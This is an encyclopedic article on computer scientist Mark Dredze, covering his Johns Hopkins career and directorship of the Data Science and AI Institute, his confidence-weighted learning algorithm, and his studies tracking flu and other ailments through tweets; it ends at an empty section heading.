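# Mark Dredze: machine learning, social media health research and Johns Hopkins

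## Education, Johns Hopkins posts and the Bloomberg role

Mark Dredze is a computer scientist who builds programs that extract information from human language and uses them mostly in public health and medicine. He has been on the faculty of Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore since 2009 and is the John C. Malone Professor of Computer Science. On 1 November 2025 he became the first director of the university's Data Science and AI Institute (DSAI). He has also worked part-time for Bloomberg L.P., the financial data and news company. His best-known studies used Twitter posts to track influenza and the argument over vaccines. In 2023 he and his colleagues compared a chatbot's answers to medical questions with physicians' answers.

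A few terms recur throughout his work. Machine learning means building programs that make predictions from patterns in example data instead of from hand-written rules. Natural language processing, or NLP, is the branch of computer science that analyses and produces human language. A classifier is a program that assigns an item, such as a product review or a tweet, to one of a fixed set of categories. Researchers usually train and test classifiers on labelled data, which are examples that someone has already marked with the correct answer. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns to predict the next word from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions and write.

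### Education and early jobs

Dredze completed bachelor's degrees in computer science and computer engineering at Northwestern University in 2003, with a minor in psychology. His Johns Hopkins Medicine profile, *Mark H. Dredze*, lists a 2004 master's from Yeshiva University, which was in Modern Jewish History. He completed his doctorate in computer science at the University of Pennsylvania in 2009 under Fernando Pereira, with a thesis on using machine learning to help people manage their email.

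He also worked as a software engineer and researcher at Microsoft, IBM and Google, according to the local news site Baltimore Fishbowl, which gives no dates. A biography from his first years at Johns Hopkins already lists all three companies, so he probably held these jobs before his doctorate or close to it.

### From research scientist to full professor

His first title at Johns Hopkins was assistant research professor of computer science. In a short autobiography on the lecture site VideoLectures, which accompanies a talk he gave at a 2010 summer school, he said he was based primarily at the Human Language Technology Center of Excellence, a Johns Hopkins centre for research on software that processes speech and text. He listed his recent topics as online learning, semi-supervised learning, "intelligent email" and domain adaptation. A profile by ebiquity, a research group at the University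 of Maryland, Baltimore County, adds that he was a senior research scientist at the centre. He and members of ebiquity published together in 2009 and 2010, including a paper on paying online workers to mark names in tweets, so his interest in Twitter as a source of data goes back almost to his arrival at Johns Hopkins.

Dredze later became the John C. Malone Associate Professor of Computer Science and then the John C. Malone Professor. The chair is named after the cable-television executive, a Johns Hopkins graduate. The exact dates of the promotions are hard to determine. The medical school profile lists him as an associate professor and includes papers from 2016, which suggests that he held that rank in 2016 or later. He was a full professor by October 2025.

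Dredze is a member of several of the university's research centres, including the Center for Language and Speech Processing, where researchers study how computers handle spoken and written language, and the Malone Center for Engineering in Healthcare, where engineers and clinicians work together on patient care. He is also affiliated with the Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the US government. He has served as his department's associate head for research and strategic initiatives.

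Dredze's School of Medicine appointment is the one most directly related to his research. The older profile describes it as a secondary appointment in the Department of Health Sciences Informatics. By 2025 it was a joint appointment in the Biomedical Informatics and Data Science section, part of the Division of General Internal Medicine. Besides computer science papers, he has published in medical and public health journals such as *JAMA* and *Vaccine*, on subjects including tobacco, vaccination, mental health, drug use and gun violence. He also develops methods for extracting information from medical records.

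Baltimore Fishbowl reported that Dredze had more than 350 publications when he became director. In 2019 the Foundation for the Advancement of Health Education gave him its Ann E. Nolte Writing Award for a paper on Twitter bots and Russian trolls in the vaccine debate, and in 2024 he received the Optum Research Award.

### The Bloomberg post

On the social network Bluesky, Dredze (2025) listed his Johns Hopkins chair first, followed by a part-time job at Bloomberg L.P., where his title is visiting research scientist. When he started there is less clear. He was working with Bloomberg staff by 2023, when he co-authored the paper on BloombergGPT, a large language model for finance, and he still listed the job in October 2025, when Johns Hopkins announced his directorship.

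The Bloomberg name also appears throughout Johns Hopkins because Michael Bloomberg, who founded the company, is a major donor to the university. The Bloomberg Distinguished Professorships, which are important to DSAI, carry his name. These are university posts, separate from Dredze's job at the company.

### The AI-X Foundry and the directorship

Dredze moved into administration before DSAI had a permanent head. In 2023 he was director of research at the Johns Hopkins AI-X Foundry, a university initiative that, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine, promotes AI research and its use in health, scientific discovery and safety. Fortune described its focus more narrowly, as collaboration between humans and AI. The Johns Hopkins AI-X Foundry (2023) advertised a day-long symposium for 27 September on how AI was affecting research in fields from medicine to the arts.

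The university had announced the much larger institute that summer. In December 2023 the Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, traced the idea to the Johns Hopkins COVID-19 dashboard, the online map of cases and deaths that engineers at the university launched in January 2020. The map drew more than 2.5 billion views, and as it grew, the Applied Physics Laboratory and experts from other disciplines joined the project. Denis Wirtz, the vice provost for research, said that administrators wanted to repeat this kind of collaboration across the university, and that the dashboard had helped them persuade donors. One donor, whom Wirtz would not name, gave an undisclosed sum.

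Johns Hopkins already had plenty of AI research, but it was spread over many centres. The AI-X Foundry, the Malone Center and the Center for Language and Speech Processing were to contribute to the new institute. "We had a lot of suburbs," said Rama Chellappa, a computer vision researcher and one of the two interim co-directors. "We didn't have a downtown." The other co-director was K. T. Ramesh, the university's senior adviser on AI. The institute's name took time to settle, and The Daily Record's *New Johns Hopkins institute aims to make Baltimore an AI hub* (2024) still called it the Data Science and Translation Institute.

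By August 2025 Chellappa was the sole interim director and Dredze was interim deputy director. Dredze briefed congressional staff and reporters on AI and helped recruit faculty; the institute announced 22 new arrivals that month. Johns Hopkins chose him as permanent director after an international search and announced the appointment in mid-October. He took over on 1 November, so the Johns Hopkins Data Science and AI Institute (2025) still called Chellappa its interim director on 22 October.

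In its advertisement for the post, *Director of the Data Science, AI, and Translation Institute*, Johns Hopkins University asked for someone to set the institute's scientific direction, manage its operations and finances, and raise money from philanthropy, government and industry. Department chairs take part in recruiting, but the director and the dean of engineering have the final say over hiring for 80 faculty positions.

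### What the institute is

DSAI is a research and teaching institute based in the Whiting School of Engineering, with members across the rest of the university. More than 150 Johns Hopkins academics were already affiliated with it when Dredze took over. The plan adds 110 faculty posts, 80 in the engineering school and 30 Bloomberg Distinguished Professorships, whose holders work across two or more schools or departments. The university had filled nearly half of the engineering posts by October 2025.

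Other sources give different totals. In August 2025 The Banner reported 140 new faculty and researchers, along with 750 doctoral students, and Johns Hopkins University's job advertisement *Tenure-Track Faculty 2025-2026* gives 150 new faculty positions. The Banner's figure may include research staff as well as professors. The figure of 110 has the clearer basis because it breaks down into two defined types of post, and press coverage still used it in June 2026.

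According to the same job advertisement, the institute is hiring in the basic methods of AI, robots and other physical systems, health, scientific discovery, and the policy and ethics of AI. Dredze has worked on both the methods and the health applications. For policy, the university has pointed to Gillian Hadfield, a Bloomberg Distinguished Professor who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) and on how societies should govern AI.

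When he was appointed, Dredze said he wanted to "transform the university for the age of AI", which he said would take a strong core and partnerships throughout the institution. He also spoke of developing fundamental methods and finding new applications for them. The hiring plan has a similar structure, with 80 people in one school to form the core and 30 others to connect it to the rest of the university.

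### The first year

Work on the institute's two buildings began in January 2026, on the edge of the Homewood campus in north Baltimore. Saeed (2026) reported in *DSAI construction*, an article for the student newspaper, that the buildings will have a combined 465,000 square feet, down from 690,000 in an earlier design with an underground car park. The largest building now on the campus has 238,000 square feet. The university expects to finish in 2029, and until then the DSAI team is working from temporary space at Mt. Washington, elsewhere in the city.

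Neighbours have fought the project over its size, the felling of mature oaks and storm runoff into a nearby stream, and more than 2,000 people signed a petition against it. They also worry about how much electricity it will use. The university maintains that the complex is not a data centre and will need no more power than a typical academic building. Ted Eccleston, a resident, used the university's own figure of 20 watts per square foot to estimate a demand of about 10 megawatts, which he compared to that of a mid-sized data centre. The current floor area gives 9.3 megawatts, assuming every square foot draws its full allowance at once. The institute's supporting data centre is on another site, in East Baltimore. The Banner's *Johns Hopkins already leads the medical world* (2026) put its cost at $196 million, of which the state is paying $9 million.

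Johns Hopkins University accepted applications until 23 January 2026 for a DSAI postdoctoral fellowship open to scholars from any discipline. In May the university's president, Ronald Daniels, said in *Interview with President Ronald J. Daniels on campus construction, foreign affairs* (Nguyen and Saeed, 2026) that the plan had become much more specific since 2023 but was fundamentally unchanged. He described a continuing exchange between the methods at the centre and the expertise of other fields, from precision medicine to the digital humanities. He also wanted the university's scholars, particularly in its new School of Government and Policy, to examine the ethics of AI, its effects on privacy and the rules that should govern it.

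Dredze made a related argument to The Banner in June. "Guardrails are critical," he said. He thought the first question was who would look into them, and that universities had to be part of the answer. In his view, companies are usually good at building products and making money, but some are less good at assessing risks, putting social needs first and keeping the public's voice in the process.

That argument assumes universities can pay for such work without depending on the companies concerned, and the money has become harder to find. The Banner reported that federal grants for new and ongoing research at Johns Hopkins fell by 43% in 2025, a loss of more than $500 million. Daniels, counting only new awards, said they were about $450 million below a normal year, and that new awards in 2026 were running a further 73% below the year before. He said the university would look to industry and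 foundations, among other sources, to replace the money. The chip company Nvidia has already helped develop a surgical robot in the laboratory of Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at the university. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much DSAI itself relies on corporate money, because officials have declined to give its overall budget or identify all of its funders.

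## Learning algorithms tested on labelled text

For his doctorate, Dredze studied email, which was overwhelming office workers who used it for scheduling, filing and managing tasks as well as correspondence. The email studies he and his colleagues published in 2008 are small, but they use the same method as most of his early work. The researchers train a program on part of a labelled collection and count how many answers it gets right on the rest.

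### Intelligent email

In *Intelligent Email*, Dredze, Brooks and colleagues (2008) built a program that marks incoming messages that need a reply. Four people labelled 2,391 of their own messages by hand, and about a third needed a reply. The researchers used these labels rather than records of what each person had done because overloaded people often fail to answer messages they agree they should have answered, and programs trained on that behaviour did very badly.

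The words of a message are not enough to predict whether a recipient needs to reply. If someone writes to Merrick about a client's visit and copies in Tahlia, both receive the same text, but Merrick should probably answer and Tahlia need not. The program therefore also used facts about the sender and the user, such as whether the sender was in the user's address book and how often the user had replied to that person.

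The researchers scored the program by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged messages that needed a reply) and recall (the share of messages needing a reply that the program flagged). F1 is low if either one is low. The program averaged 0.67, against 0.52 for simple rules based on question marks, words such as "urgent" and the address book. Those rules were a weak baseline, since flagging every message would have scored about 0.5. Agreement between human labellers is a better comparison, and on two of the mailboxes it reached an F1 of 0.77.

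A new user has no labelled mail, so the researchers also trained the program on three mailboxes and tested it on the fourth. Scores fell by 0.03 to 0.10 for three users and rose from 0.47 to 0.63 for the other, whose mail had been unusually hard to classify. The researchers looked into why but could not explain it. With only four mailboxes, one unusual user changes the average considerably.

They had far more data for attachments. They took 15,000 sent messages from the Enron collection, staff email made public after the energy company collapsed, and trained a program to predict which ones carried a document. Some email software had written the names of attached files into the message text, so the team first removed these traces, which would have revealed the answer. A rule that looked for "attach" and its variants had an F1 of 0.58. It was usually right when it flagged a message but missed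 more than half of those with attachments. The trained program found two-thirds of the messages with attachments at about the same precision, for an F1 of 0.74.

A weakness of the labels is that they record whether a message had an attachment rather than whether it should have had one. If an Enron employee forgot to attach a file, the message is labelled as not needing one, although this is the case in which a warning would help. Such messages are probably too rare to change the result of the comparison with the keyword rule.

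In a second paper with the main title *Intelligent Email*, Dredze, Wallach and colleagues (2008) added keywords that summarise a message in the inbox. Hanna Wallach, then at the University of Massachusetts, worked with Dredze on choosing the keywords using topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together. In a note about meeting at 11:15 to discuss the Enron budget, "11:15am" is too specific to be a good keyword and "Enron" is too general, because it appears throughout the mailbox. The team tested the keywords by using them in place of the full message to predict its folder and recipients. The keywords outperformed a standard word-frequency method in every test and occasionally outperformed the full message. The reply and attachment programs were already part of IRIS, a desktop assistant, and developers were adding the attachment program to a government email client.

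### Moving a classifier between domains

A program trained on one person's mail may do badly on another's, and the same problem arises whenever the kind of text changes. Researchers call a kind of text with its own vocabulary and habits a domain. For example, Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011) quoted product reviews that called a book "packed with fascinating info" and a kitchen appliance "a breeze to clean up", and others that complained about a predictable plot and something "leaking on my countertop". A classifier trained on book reviews has little basis for giving "leaking" a negative weight. Labelling new reviews for every type of product would solve this, but it is expensive.

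Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, tried to do without the new labels. John Blitzer, another of Pereira's doctoral students, had helped develop structural correspondence learning, which the three adapted to reviews. The method starts from pivots, words such as "excellent" or "terrible" that are common in both domains and mean much the same in each. It uses unlabelled reviews from both domains to train a predictor for each pivot, which estimates from the other words in a review whether the pivot also appears. "Fascinating" may help predict "excellent" in book reviews, and "breeze" may do the same in kitchen reviews.

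The method then compresses these predictors into a small set of extra features, on which "fascinating" and "breeze" have similar values. A classifier trained on labelled book reviews with these features can therefore treat "breeze" as a sign of a positive review without any labelled kitchen reviews.

Blitzer and colleagues reported that this cut the error due to adaptation by an average of 46% compared with an ordinary classifier, and by 30% compared with the original form of the method. Those percentages apply only to the extra mistakes that come from changing domains, and on average more than half of the ordinary classifier's extra mistakes remained. For example, if a classifier trained on kitchen reviews gets 15% of kitchen reviews wrong and one trained on book reviews gets 25% of them wrong, the extra error is 10 points, and a 46% cut would lower the total from 25% to 20.4%.

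They also found a measure of similarity between domains that corresponded to how well a classifier trained on one domain worked on another. A company with a limited budget could use it to pick the few product types whose labels would be most useful for the others. In *Candidate talk*, a lecture at Microsoft, Blitzer gave a mathematical bound on the error in a new domain. The bound supports the intuition behind the method, that good features make the two domains look alike while preserving the differences that matter for the task. The Amazon reviews became a standard test set, and researchers were still testing new adaptation methods on them a decade later.

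### Confidence-weighted learning

Dredze's main contribution to machine learning methods is a way to decide how much each new example should change a classifier. He developed it with Pereira and Koby Crammer, who was also at Pennsylvania.

A linear classifier assigns a numerical weight to every feature of a text, usually a word or a pair of neighbouring words. To classify a review, it adds up the weights of the features present and predicts that the review is positive if the total is positive. If x lists the features of the text and w lists their weights, the prediction is the sign of w · x. The correct label y is +1 or −1, so the margin, y(w · x), is positive when the prediction is right.

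In online learning, the program makes a prediction for one example, receives the right answer, adjusts the weights and goes on to the next example, so it never has to hold the whole collection in memory. Batch methods work on all the examples together. One established online method was the passive-aggressive rule, which Crammer and others had published in 2006. It leaves the weights unchanged if the margin is at least 1, and otherwise makes the smallest change that brings the margin up to 1.

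The passive-aggressive rule suits language badly because most words are rare, and the rare ones are often informative. *Confidence-Weighted Linear Classification* (Dredze, Crammer and Pereira, 2008) gives the example of a negative review that reads "I liked this author, but found the book dull." The program has already seen "liked" many times and has a good weight for it, while "dull" may be new. The rule changes both weights by the same amount, which makes the good estimate worse and corrects the poor one too little.

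They solved this by storing a mean and a variance for each feature. The mean μ is the best current estimate of the weight, and the variance is large when that estimate is uncertain. The weights then follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with the variances collected in a table Σ. The margin of a text also follows a Gaussian distribution, with mean M = y(μ · x). If each feature records only whether a word occurs, the margin's variance V is the sum of the variances of the words present.

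After each example, the algorithm requires that weights drawn from this distribution classify the example correctly with at least a chosen probability η:

Pr(y(w · x) ≥ 0) ≥ η

This is the same as requiring M ≥ φ√V, where φ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share η of the area to its left. A text full of uncertain words therefore needs a larger margin than one of familiar words.

Many distributions would satisfy the requirement. The algorithm takes the one closest to the old distribution in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This changes what the program has learned from earlier examples as little as possible.

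The square root caused a difficulty, because with it the problem is not convex, and standard methods for finding the best solution rely on convexity. Dredze and his co-authors dropped the root and required M ≥ φV instead. This gave them two short update formulas:

new μ = μ + αyΣx

new Σ⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + 2αφ diag(x²)

The first formula moves each mean towards the right answer by an amount proportional to its variance, so uncertain weights move furthest. The second adds to the inverse variance of every feature in the text. Variances can therefore only shrink, and a word's weight becomes harder to move the more often the word has taken part in an update. The step size α is zero if the requirement already holds. Otherwise, putting the updated values back into M = φV gives a quadratic equation, whose larger root is

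α = (−(1 + 2φM) + √((1 + 2φM)² − 8φ(M − φV))) / (4φV)

A full version would also track how each pair of weights varies together. With a million features, common in language work, there are about half a trillion pairs, so the practical algorithm keeps only each weight's own variance, as "diag" indicates in the second formula.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose "liked" has a weight of 0.8 and a variance of 0.05, while "dull" has a weight of 0 and a variance of 1. A negative review contains both words, the other words have no weight and can be ignored, and φ is 1. The weights add up to 0.8, so the classifier wrongly predicts a positive review. M is −0.8, V is 1.05, and the formula gives α of about 1.07. The weight of "liked" falls by 1.07 × 0.05, or about 0.05, and the weight of "dull" falls by about 1.07.

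| | Weight of "liked" | Weight of "dull" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| After the passive-aggressive rule | −0.10 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| After the confidence-weighted rule | 0.75 | −1.07 | −0.32 |

Both rules now classify this review correctly, and the passive-aggressive rule does so by the wider margin. But the passive-aggressive rule has given "liked" a negative weight, so it will misclassify the next review that says only "I liked it". The confidence-weighted rule barely changes the weight of "liked". It also cuts the variance of "dull" from 1 to about 0.32, so the next review containing "dull" will change that word's weight less.

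The probability of classifying the review correctly rises from about 22% to 70%. This is below the required η of 84%, which corresponds to a φ of 1. Most of the shortfall comes from dropping the square root, which loosens the requirement whenever V is below 1.

### Results on twelve tasks

Dredze and colleagues tested the algorithm on 12 tasks, each of which involved sorting 1,800 or 2,000 texts into two equally sized categories. Six tasks used positive and negative Amazon reviews, three used similar internet discussion groups, and three used neighbouring categories of Reuters news. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the texts into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating this until each part has been used for testing.

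The new algorithm had a lower error than the passive-aggressive rule on all 12 tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on nine. The error fell from 4.2% to 1.8% in telling electronics posts from medical ones and from 17.4% to 14.1% on reviews of electronics, but only from 17.8% to 17.65% on one of the Reuters tasks. The team also compared the new algorithm with a support vector machine, a widely used batch method that finds the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. The support vector machine did better on two tasks, one with political discussion groups and one with business news, and worse on the other ten. The researchers tuned each method's settings on one random run over the same data, so the reported errors are probably slightly too low for all the methods.

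The new algorithm also needed less training and was close to its best after a single pass through the data. Its error fell by 3.7% between the first and fifth passes, compared with 12.4% for the passive-aggressive rule.

The practical algorithm solves its problem only approximately, because it works out the update as if it were tracking pairs of weights and then discards the pairs. In the example above, the approximate update leaves a margin of 0.32 instead of the required 0.36. The exact update would have pushed "dull" a little further, to −1.10. The team also ran a version that found the exact solution with separate variances. Surprisingly, it did no better than the passive-aggressive rule, with a lower error on only half of the tasks.

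Meeting the requirement in full on every one of thousands of examples makes the classifier overfit, which means it learns accidental features of its training texts. Crammer, Dredze and Pereira (2012) later found evidence of this in *Confidence-Weighted Linear Classification for Text Categorization*. The exact versions classified nearly 100% of their training texts correctly but did worse on new ones. They were ahead after the first pass and then stopped improving, while the approximate versions continued to improve. The approximation had been made for speed, but it also limited overfitting.

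### The convex version and the journal paper

In *Exact Convex Confidence-Weighted Learning*, later in 2008, Crammer, Dredze and Pereira kept the square root by rewriting the problem in terms of the square root of Σ. This makes the problem convex without changing the original probability requirement, which is what "exact" refers to in the title. For text, this version still discards the pairs. They proved that the initial variance has no effect on the number of mistakes and put an upper limit on that number. The limit holds only if some set of weights classifies every example correctly, which is often untrue of real text. The new version did better on eight of the same 12 tasks, but the improvements were not significant, so its main value was theoretical.

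The 2012 journal paper brought the confidence-weighted versions together and tested them on 17 text tasks, including spam filtering. On every task, at least one version beat all the older online methods. This comparison favours the new methods, because there were several versions and the best one varied from task to task. On its own, the version from the first paper beat the passive-aggressive rule on 14 of the 17 tasks. It lost by almost three points on video reviews, where it had won clearly in 2008. Training was much faster than with batch methods. On a web spam task, it took one or two seconds, compared with 103 for a support vector machine.

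The paper also covered images of handwritten digits, where the advantage disappeared. An older online method had the lowest error among the online methods on four of the five pairs of digits and tied on the fifth. This fits the original reasoning, since images have nothing quite like rare words.

Results on two much larger collections are consistent with this. Confidence-weighted learning beat the passive-aggressive rule by more than one percentage point on a million Amazon reviews, but did worse than it on about 800,000 Reuters stories. The review collection had more than 13 distinct features for every document, while the Reuters collection had about one for every three documents, so far more of the review features were rare. Crammer and colleagues offered this explanation, but added that their algorithm might have been overfitting the Reuters data.

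The variances are also useful when a collection is too large for one computer. Several computers can each train a classifier on part of the data, and the weights are then averaged, with lower-variance weights counting more. On Reuters, ten classifiers combined this way beat a single one trained on everything, but on the reviews they did about one percentage point worse. Dredze and Crammer used the same idea to combine classifiers trained on different kinds of text.

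Members of the original team and other researchers extended the method to choices among more than two categories, to speech recognition and to labelling sequences of words, as *Confidence Estimation in Structured Prediction* (2011) recounts. They also worked on its most obvious weakness, which is that each update must satisfy the requirement, so one review with the wrong label can force a large change in good weights. In 2009 Crammer, Dredze and Alex Kulesza proposed AROW, a version that balances the requirement against other goals, and *Exact Soft Confidence-Weighted Learning* (2012) offered another softened form. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, noted that the derivation also depends on the Gaussian and is hard to extend to problems where the requirement does not take that form.

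### From word weights to neural networks

Tests on labelled text are a good way to find out which of two programs makes fewer mistakes on a given collection, and other people can repeat them. Dredze put the Amazon reviews on his Johns Hopkins web page so that others could do this. The tests are less informative about use outside the laboratory. Most of the small tasks had equal numbers of each answer, whereas the full collection of reviews is mostly positive, although the team reported similar gains with unequal proportions. The email papers did not measure whether people with the software forgot fewer attachments or answered more of their mail.

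During the 2010s, neural networks replaced most linear classifiers in NLP research. They represent each word as a list of numbers learned from large amounts of unlabelled text, which provides information about words that are rare in the labelled examples. This serves much of the same purpose as structural correspondence learning, on a far larger scale. Using a separate step size for every weight also became standard in training the networks, through methods such as AdaGrad and Adam. John Duchi and others proposed AdaGrad in 2010, and Crammer, Dredze and Pereira noted that it resembled their own algorithm. Confidence-weighted learning is better described as related to these methods than as their source. Changes of domain still cause errors, and in 2026 Dredze co-authored a paper on filters for AI systems that fail when the rules they enforce are new.

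## Health studies from tweets and web searches

Dredze's health research needs labels that are correct for each text and that, added up over millions of texts, measure something about a population. In most of the studies, the researchers collect public posts or search counts, filter out whatever is unrelated to health, and divide what remains by the total number of posts or searches, so that growth in a website's use is not mistaken for a rise in illness. They then compare the resulting rate with a reference standard, an outside measure such as official counts of doctor visits for flu.

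The filter can make many mistakes on individual tweets and still be useful. If the same share of irrelevant tweets gets through every week, the curve will be too high but will still rise and fall with the disease. Errors that come and go, such as those caused by a burst of news coverage, are much worse.

### Discovering ailments in tweets

Dredze did much of this work with Michael Paul, then a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins. Other researchers had already matched tweets to flu rates. In *You Are What You Tweet*, Paul and Dredze (2011) looked for other illnesses that people mentioned. From 2 billion public tweets posted between May 2009 and October 2010, they kept the 11.7 million that contained any of 20,000 phrases for illnesses, symptoms and treatments. Many of these were not about health, since people also write that they are sick of something or have "Bieber fever". Workers on Amazon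 Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled a sample, and a classifier trained on 5,128 of the labelled tweets cut the collection to about 1.5 million.

To sort them, Paul and Dredze used their Ailment Topic Aspect Model, or ATAM. It is a topic model, like the one Dredze and Wallach used to choose keywords for email, but an ordinary topic model tends to put symptoms shared by many illnesses into a group of their own. ATAM gives each tweet a single ailment and assumes that every word in it has one of three sources:

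- **Background:** common words that could appear in any tweet.
- **General topics:** words about something other than illness, such as staying at home.
- **The tweet's ailment:** words from one of three lists, for symptoms, treatments and everything else. The 20,000 phrases determine in advance which list applies to a word.

Their example is "damn flu, home with a fever watching TV." The words "flu" and "fever" belong to the ailment, with "fever" on its symptom list. "Home", "watching" and "TV" belong to a general topic, and the rest is background. The probability of seeing a given word is

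P(word) = (1 − λ)B + λ[(1 − π)T + πA]

where B, T and A are the word's probabilities under the background, the tweet's mix of topics and the relevant ailment list. The researchers set λ to 0.2, so the model expects four words in five to be background. The value of π, the share of the remaining words that concern the ailment, varies from tweet to tweet.

The program groups tweets by ailment without labels showing which ones are about flu. It starts with provisional assignments, then repeatedly goes through the collection, reassigning each tweet and word at random but favouring the choices that best fit all the other assignments. Words that often appear in the same tweet, such as "flu" and "fever", are gradually grouped under the same ailment. Articles from the health website WebMD on 20 conditions give each ailment an initial vocabulary, which the tweets can override. People then name each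 ailment after reading its list of words.

In *Discovering Health Topics in Social Media Using Topic Models*, Paul and Dredze (2014) applied ATAM to 144 million tweets from August 2011 to February 2013 that a filter had classed as health-related. Thirteen of the 20 groups the model produced made sense to a human reader. The filter's estimated precision was 68%, so roughly 46 million tweets were probably not about the writer's health. Even so, several of the groups followed official statistics and surveys.

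| Group of tweets and reference standard | ATAM | Best single keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Flu, against weekly doctor visits | 0.689 | 0.782 ("influenza") |
| Allergies, against a monthly telephone poll | 0.810 | 0.922 ("allergies") |
| Diet and exercise, against exercise rates by state | 0.534 | 0.547 ("diet") |
| Diet and exercise, against obesity rates by state | −0.631 | −0.567 ("diet") |

These are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, which is just under half for flu and about 40% for obesity. The negative correlation for obesity means that states with a larger share of tweets about diet and exercise had less obesity, but it does not imply that the people tweeting were thinner.

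The highest of the four correlations, the one for allergies, is the least certain because it covers only nine months. Treating the months as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.96. When Paul and Dredze extended the comparison to 19 months, reusing the previous year's poll where no new one existed, ATAM's correlation fell to 0.479, while that of the word "allergies" fell only to 0.877. ATAM had mixed colds in with allergies. For cancer, the correlation with the official survey was almost zero (0.03), perhaps because people tweet about sick relatives in other states or to raise awareness.

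Anyone who already knows which illness to track could often do as well as ATAM by counting one word, at least after the classifier has removed the irrelevant tweets. Paul and Dredze acknowledged this but argued that, without past health statistics to learn from, their single model found many health topics, including some that hardly anyone had studied on Twitter, such as injuries and stomach pain.

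### Separating the ill from the worried

Flu was the obvious subject for a more specialised system. Estimates from tweets can be checked against the weekly figures that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes for the share of outpatient visits that involve flu-like illness. But people tweet about flu when they are afraid of it as well as when they have it. In *Separating Fact from Fear*, Lamb, Paul and Dredze (2013) found that 47% of the relevant tweets they labelled expressed concern or awareness and 53% reported an infection.

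They used 11,990 labelled tweets to train and test a series of classifiers. One detected whether a tweet was about flu, the next whether it reported an infection, and another whether the sick person was the tweet's author. Besides short phrases, the classifiers could use lists of related words and simple grammatical patterns, which help distinguish getting the flu from getting a flu shot.

During the swine flu outbreak of 2009–10, every method followed the CDC figures closely. The mild 2011–12 season was harder to track. Keyword counts had a correlation of 0.66 with the CDC figures, compared with 0.72 for all flu tweets and 0.80 for infection tweets alone. Counting only infection tweets from users who were ill themselves lowered the correlation to 0.67, and the researchers did not know why.

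Most of the gain in Lamb and his co-authors' results seems to have come from having people label the distinction between infection and awareness. They concluded more broadly that a deeper analysis of what tweets say is worthwhile, but the grammatical features raised the F1 score for that distinction only from 0.789 to 0.799, and the classifiers behind the flu curves used little more than short phrases. The classifiers also separated the two kinds of tweets imperfectly. On the day in June 2009 when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, awareness tweets rose by 282%, but infection tweets also rose by 53%, far more than the number of sick people can have risen overnight.

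*National and Local Influenza Surveillance through Twitter* (Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze, 2013) reports how the system performed in the 2012–13 flu season, a stronger test because the researchers had built the system before the season began. Its infection counts had a correlation of 0.93 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.75 for keyword counts. New York City's health department ran a blind evaluation using its own data on emergency department visits and found correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. Keyword counts jumped when the CDC issued a press release in December and again when it held a press conference on bird flu in April, while the infection count barely moved. David Broniatowski, an engineer at George Washington University, became one of Dredze's most frequent collaborators.

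Any two curves that peak in winter will correlate to some extent, so the team also removed the seasonal pattern and compared the remaining weekly changes. The infection count still correlated well, at 0.82, but this was not significantly better than the 0.78 for keywords. In the 13 weeks when flu levels changed most, the infection count moved in the right direction 11 times and keywords only six. The filter was therefore most useful when flu levels were changing quickly, which is when hospitals most need the data.

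### Google Flu Trends and the value of old data

Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate flu levels from searches. Its engineers had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points to find the best matches. With so many candidates, some terms will match by chance or because they share a season with flu, and the engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball. From August 2011 the service overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point in the 2012–13 season its figure was more than double the CDC's. Google stopped publishing the estimates in August 2015, as *Evaluating Google, Twitter, and Wikipedia as Tools for Influenza Surveillance* records.

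Two years of overestimates are hard to attribute to alarmed news coverage, the usual explanation. Google was also changing its search engine to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, which probably led people to make more of the searches that the service was counting. Dredze's classifiers had an advantage here because they learned from the wording of tweets rather than from past flu figures. But Twitter's owners and users could change that platform just as easily.

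The failure also shows a weakness in correlation as a test, because an estimate that is always double the true level still correlates perfectly with it. In the comparison by Lamb and colleagues, Google Flu Trends followed the CDC figures better than any Twitter method in both periods. Its correlation was 0.88 in 2011–12, yet it overestimated the actual level by more than 50% that season.

Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski (2014), in *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting*, therefore measured the size of the errors. They also asked whether tweets added anything to the CDC's own recent reports, a comparison that earlier Twitter studies had left out. Their model was

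flu in week w + k = γ × (tweets in week w) + α₁, α₂ and α₃ × (CDC reports for the three weeks before w)

with the multipliers estimated from other seasons. Setting k to 0 gives an estimate of the present week, which the CDC would report about a week later. For that task, the average errors, in percentage points of doctor visits, were as follows:

| Data used | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
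| CDC reports | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Twitter | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| CDC reports and Twitter | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| CDC reports and Google Flu Trends | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

Twitter alone did worse than old CDC reports in every season, but the two together did better than either. Combining them reduced the error by 30% for the current week and by 17% to 28% for forecasts up to ten weeks ahead. Much of the benefit arose because the CDC's first figures are incomplete and change as more clinics report. When Paul and colleagues gave both models the final figures, which no forecaster would have had at the time, tweets reduced the current week's error by only 6%. Paul and Dredze had a commercial interest in the subject because Paul was on the advisory board of Sickweather, a company that tracks illness through social media, and Dredze had consulted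 for it.

### Suicide searches after "13 Reasons Why"

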